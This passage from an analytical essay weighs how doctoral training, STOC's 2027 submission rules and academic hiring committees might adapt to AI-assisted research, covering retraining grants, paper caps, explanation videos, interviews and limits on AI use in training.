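A funded place doesn't guarantee good teaching, so funders could also pay supervisors for teaching well, with part of the money depending on how their students do in an outside examination. Supervisors would then be tempted to coach students for the exam and turn away applicants who might do badly. Examiners can limit the coaching by asking each student about their own project, but they can do little about which applicants supervisors accept.

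Another option is to fund people who can change field, which suits early arrival better than starting new doctorates. Two years of stipend at the National Institutes of Health's rate for a new postdoc comes to about $127,000, less than half the cost of a doctorate. The chance that AI has not yet arrived when the training ends is also higher:

| Yearly hazard | After two years of retraining | After a doctorate of 5.6 years |
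|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 87% | 68% |
| 0.20 | 67% | 33% |

Schmidt Science Fellows, a philanthropic programme, already pays new PhDs to work in a discipline other than their own. Applicants to such a scheme could present a neighbouring topic as a new field to get two more years of funding, so funders should require a host from a different discipline. Retraining also moves researchers between subjects without increasing their total number, so it is a poor response to late arrival.

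### STOC's experiment

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027 because AI makes it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. People who submit such papers might not be able to answer basic questions at the conference. The 99-member programme committee limits each author to five submissions, makes every submission public under its authors' names, and requires a video of an author explaining the work, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it. The committee calls these rules experiments.

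The cap rewards authors for choosing their best work. STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, or perhaps many more without new rules. In November its public list showed 1,665. Nobody knows how many there would have been without the cap, but a limit of five papers per author wouldn't stop a thousand newcomers from submitting one each. Four colleagues who wrote 20 papers together could get around the cap by each putting their name alone on five. Each would have to give up credit for the other fifteen, which makes this cap harder to evade than arXiv's, where a joint paper counts only against the person who uploads it.

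The video gives an advantage to authors who can explain their work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, it should last 20 to 30 minutes and cover why the problem matters, the ideas behind the proofs and the main difficulties. AI may help with the slides and editing, but a listed author has to appear and give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

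An author can pass this by rehearsing an AI-written script and recording it until it sounds right. Only one author has to speak, and nobody asks questions. Rehearsing a good explanation may teach the author something, but live questions would be a much better test and might take less time. Watching 1,665 videos of 25 minutes each would take about seven hours per committee member, while asking questions about each paper for ten minutes would take less than three, plus the work of arranging the calls.

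Publishing authors' names makes them accountable for their papers and helps the committee avoid conflicts of interest, but it could also favour famous people. *AI时代的劳动力市场，还能正常运转吗？* (冷眸, 2026) describes a theoretical model of hiring developed by four researchers at Stanford and Cornell. When AI makes written applications less informative, employers in the model rely more on work experience, which most hurts people who would suit the job but have no experience. A reviewer who can't tell from a paper whether its author understands it may similarly trust a well-known name. The model concerns job applicants, but its remedy could work here too. Newcomers would get a chance to show what they can do in an intermediate test that takes less effort to run than the full evaluation that follows.

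Disclosure rules are the easiest to evade, since an author can say nothing. STOC's *Call for Papers* requires authors to disclose substantive use of AI but exempts minor copy-editing of their own text. It also requires every listed author to be human and makes the authors responsible for the submission.

### Three papers and a conversation

Hiring committees have the same problem as conferences, with more at stake for the applicants. In *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow discusses a solution proposed by a group of theory faculty. They urged committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them.

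This removes the reward for producing many papers with AI, but it favors people who published before the cut-off. A postdoc with ten earlier papers can present thirteen, while a student who started in autumn 2026 can present three.

The optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts thinks much of Europe already has a better version. Huiberts explains in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that applicants attach three papers of any date to a CV and a research statement, and the committee reads them. Britain's national evaluation of universities and German and Dutch funders also limit the number of works they consider, and the European Research Council allows up to ten. Under a three-paper rule, a new paper helps applicants only if it is better than their third-best one, so they have little reason to rush out weak results. Huiberts publishes about one paper a year and has found stable employment. The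 practice is far from universal. Every committee Huiberts has served on asked for three papers, but only one or two of the jobs Huiberts applied for did.

A limit on papers doesn't stop an applicant from generating a hundred with AI and submitting the best three. If one in twenty were outstanding, the applicant would have about five to choose from. Huiberts is right that a weekend project with ChatGPT would show neither an applicant's abilities nor how they spend their time, but a committee may not be able to recognise such a paper now that AI can produce important mathematics. The theory faculty's test of understanding is therefore at least as important as their three-paper limit.

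Frank Calegari, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, would assess job candidates through conversation. According to IT之家's *芝加哥大学教授：AI 时代数学人才招聘将更看重研究愿景与表达能力*, he thinks 30 minutes face to face is enough to tell those with a clear research vision from those who mass-produce poor results. He adds that departments that hire this way have a duty to teach their own students to explain mathematics better.

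Nobody has tested whether a half-hour interview is long enough. Interviewing 400 applicants would take one person 200 hours, so a department would need to read some papers first to choose perhaps 20 people to interview. Confident speakers and people fluent in the interviewer's language would have an advantage. Committees can reduce this advantage by asking everyone specific questions about their work, such as what goes wrong in a proof without one of its assumptions. Meeting in person also makes it harder for a candidate to get answers from AI during the interview.

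Students need to know about such changes early, since they choose projects years before they apply for jobs. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Harlev (2026), a doctoral student at Cornell, asks hiring committees to state in this season's job listings which activities they expect to remain valuable, and then to weight those activities heavily. Adding this to a listing takes almost no effort, but a department has to agree on what it values and keep its word when a candidate with a spectacular AI-assisted result applies.

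### Neutral rules and jobs for people who use AI

Section 2 of the CoNRS's *Note on the use of generative AI models* (2026) sets rules for a committee that evaluates researchers and job candidates for CNRS, France's national research organisation. The committee will neither penalise nor encourage candidates' use of AI. It asks them to describe how they use AI in general and in each work they select, and it judges only a few works. For junior research posts, it now gives more weight to scientific autonomy, which includes developing one's own ideas and starting new collaborations. Candidates should explain why their research problems are important, although AI can help write that explanation too.

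The French committee voted unanimously never to use generative AI in its own work, even to summarise an application, whereas STOC lets reviewers use AI. The ban protects confidential documents and ensures that people do the judging, but it takes them more time. Outsiders can't easily check that members keep the promise. The note also says that researchers must not deliberately work on ideas they learned from colleagues who are pursuing them, unless they seek a collaboration. Some early-career mathematicians said that fear of AI-assisted competition made them reluctant to discuss unfinished work, and this rule would help if people obeyed it.

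Some American universities are openly hiring people who use AI. *Harvard Science Division Launches Five AI-Related Faculty Searches* (Gerstein and Mahajan, 2026) reports that Harvard's science departments opened at least five searches for such people during a hiring freeze. The dean of science had told department chairs that these searches were their only chance to get new posts within a year. That gave departments a reason to describe whatever post they already wanted as an AI post.

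Washington University in St. Louis plans to hire more than 30 AI-related professors over three years and has already received over 500 applications, according to WashU's *AI faculty search underway* (2026). It is looking for people with deep expertise in their own fields. This is sensible because a professor hired in 2027 may stay for 30 years, and skill with the AI tools of 2026 will be out of date long before they leave.

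### Do students need the routine work?

The deepest disagreement about doctoral training is over how students develop judgement. Moreno and colleagues, the physicists whose AI agents analysed collider data, think most analysis code requires little physics insight and that writing it teaches students little after a short initial phase. They argue that if AI writes the code, students can spend the time asking good questions and evaluating results, as their professors already do.

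The essay by pracheeac argues that American life-science students spend much of their first two years reading to catch up with current research, and practise choosing important problems only a handful of times. If AI did most of the literature work, they could practise this throughout the doctorate. The essay cites Alpha School as a precedent, where children learn academic content with AI in the morning and work on harder problems for the rest of the day. It doesn't cite any doctoral programme that has tested the idea. A reader who was new to research worried about being misled, having seen AI cite papers that don't exist and attribute claims to papers that don't contain them.

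In *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming*, Zhang (2026), a sociologist at Stony Brook University, warns of a "pedagogical crisis" in graduate training. Zhang argues that every stage of research includes both work AI can do well and work it can't. Cleaning survey data, for example, is mostly routine, but someone has to decide whether a person who reports working 100 hours a week made a mistake or has two jobs. A student who hands all the cleaning to AI never learns to make that decision.

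In one of the physics analyses, the agents checked how well their model of Higgs boson data fitted the measurements, but they had programmed the test wrongly, so every fit looked nearly perfect. They later replaced the test themselves. A physicist who had fitted many models would probably have been suspicious at once, because real data seldom fit that well. People can learn this from routine work, but they might need only twenty fits rather than five years of them.

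Universities could therefore require a limited amount of work without AI. Suppose this adds half a year to a five-year doctorate, at a cost of $26,500. If researchers have no value after AI arrives, the practice must make graduates about 5 percent more useful at the lower hazard, and about 12 percent at the higher one, to make up for their later start. The requirement therefore makes more sense if AI is likely to arrive later. In short experiments on learning with AI, losing practice sometimes did more harm than that, but nobody has measured the effect over a whole doctorate. Students could easily use AI at home despite a ban, so supervisors would need to watch some of the work or ask about it afterwards.

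Having students analyse a small dataset alone and then compare their answers with AI's makes sense whether or not routine work teaches judgement, because the comparison also teaches them to evaluate AI. It is also cheap, at least in particle physics, where each of the AI agents' analyses took about ten hours on a $200-a-month subscription.

Having students choose many problems will teach them little unless they find out whether they chose well, and AI's speed could also fix that. If AI can carry out a standard analysis overnight, a student can see the next day what a question leads to. Where experiments take years, students could rank old research proposals and compare their rankings with how the research turned out.

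Both sides also have reason to support teaching verification. Moreno and colleagues want physicists to learn how AI systems fail, how to read code they didn't write, and how to give agents precise instructions without removing all room for judgement. They suggest that collaborations might require someone to rebuild key results independently, which students could do as training. Experimental design belongs in the same course, because a student who knows what a good control looks like can notice when an AI has left it out. Live examinations also suit either view, because they test what students understand regardless of how they learned it. Paying students directly gives them time for exercises that produce no new paper.

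The more extreme reforms depend on disputed claims about how students learn judgement. Dropping programming from a physics doctorate would be a mistake if students learn judgement by writing code, and even Moreno and colleagues want them to keep the skill so that they can check what agents write. Banning AI for the whole doctorate would produce graduates who had never supervised an AI, and it would be a mistake if students learn judgement mainly by choosing questions and evaluating results.
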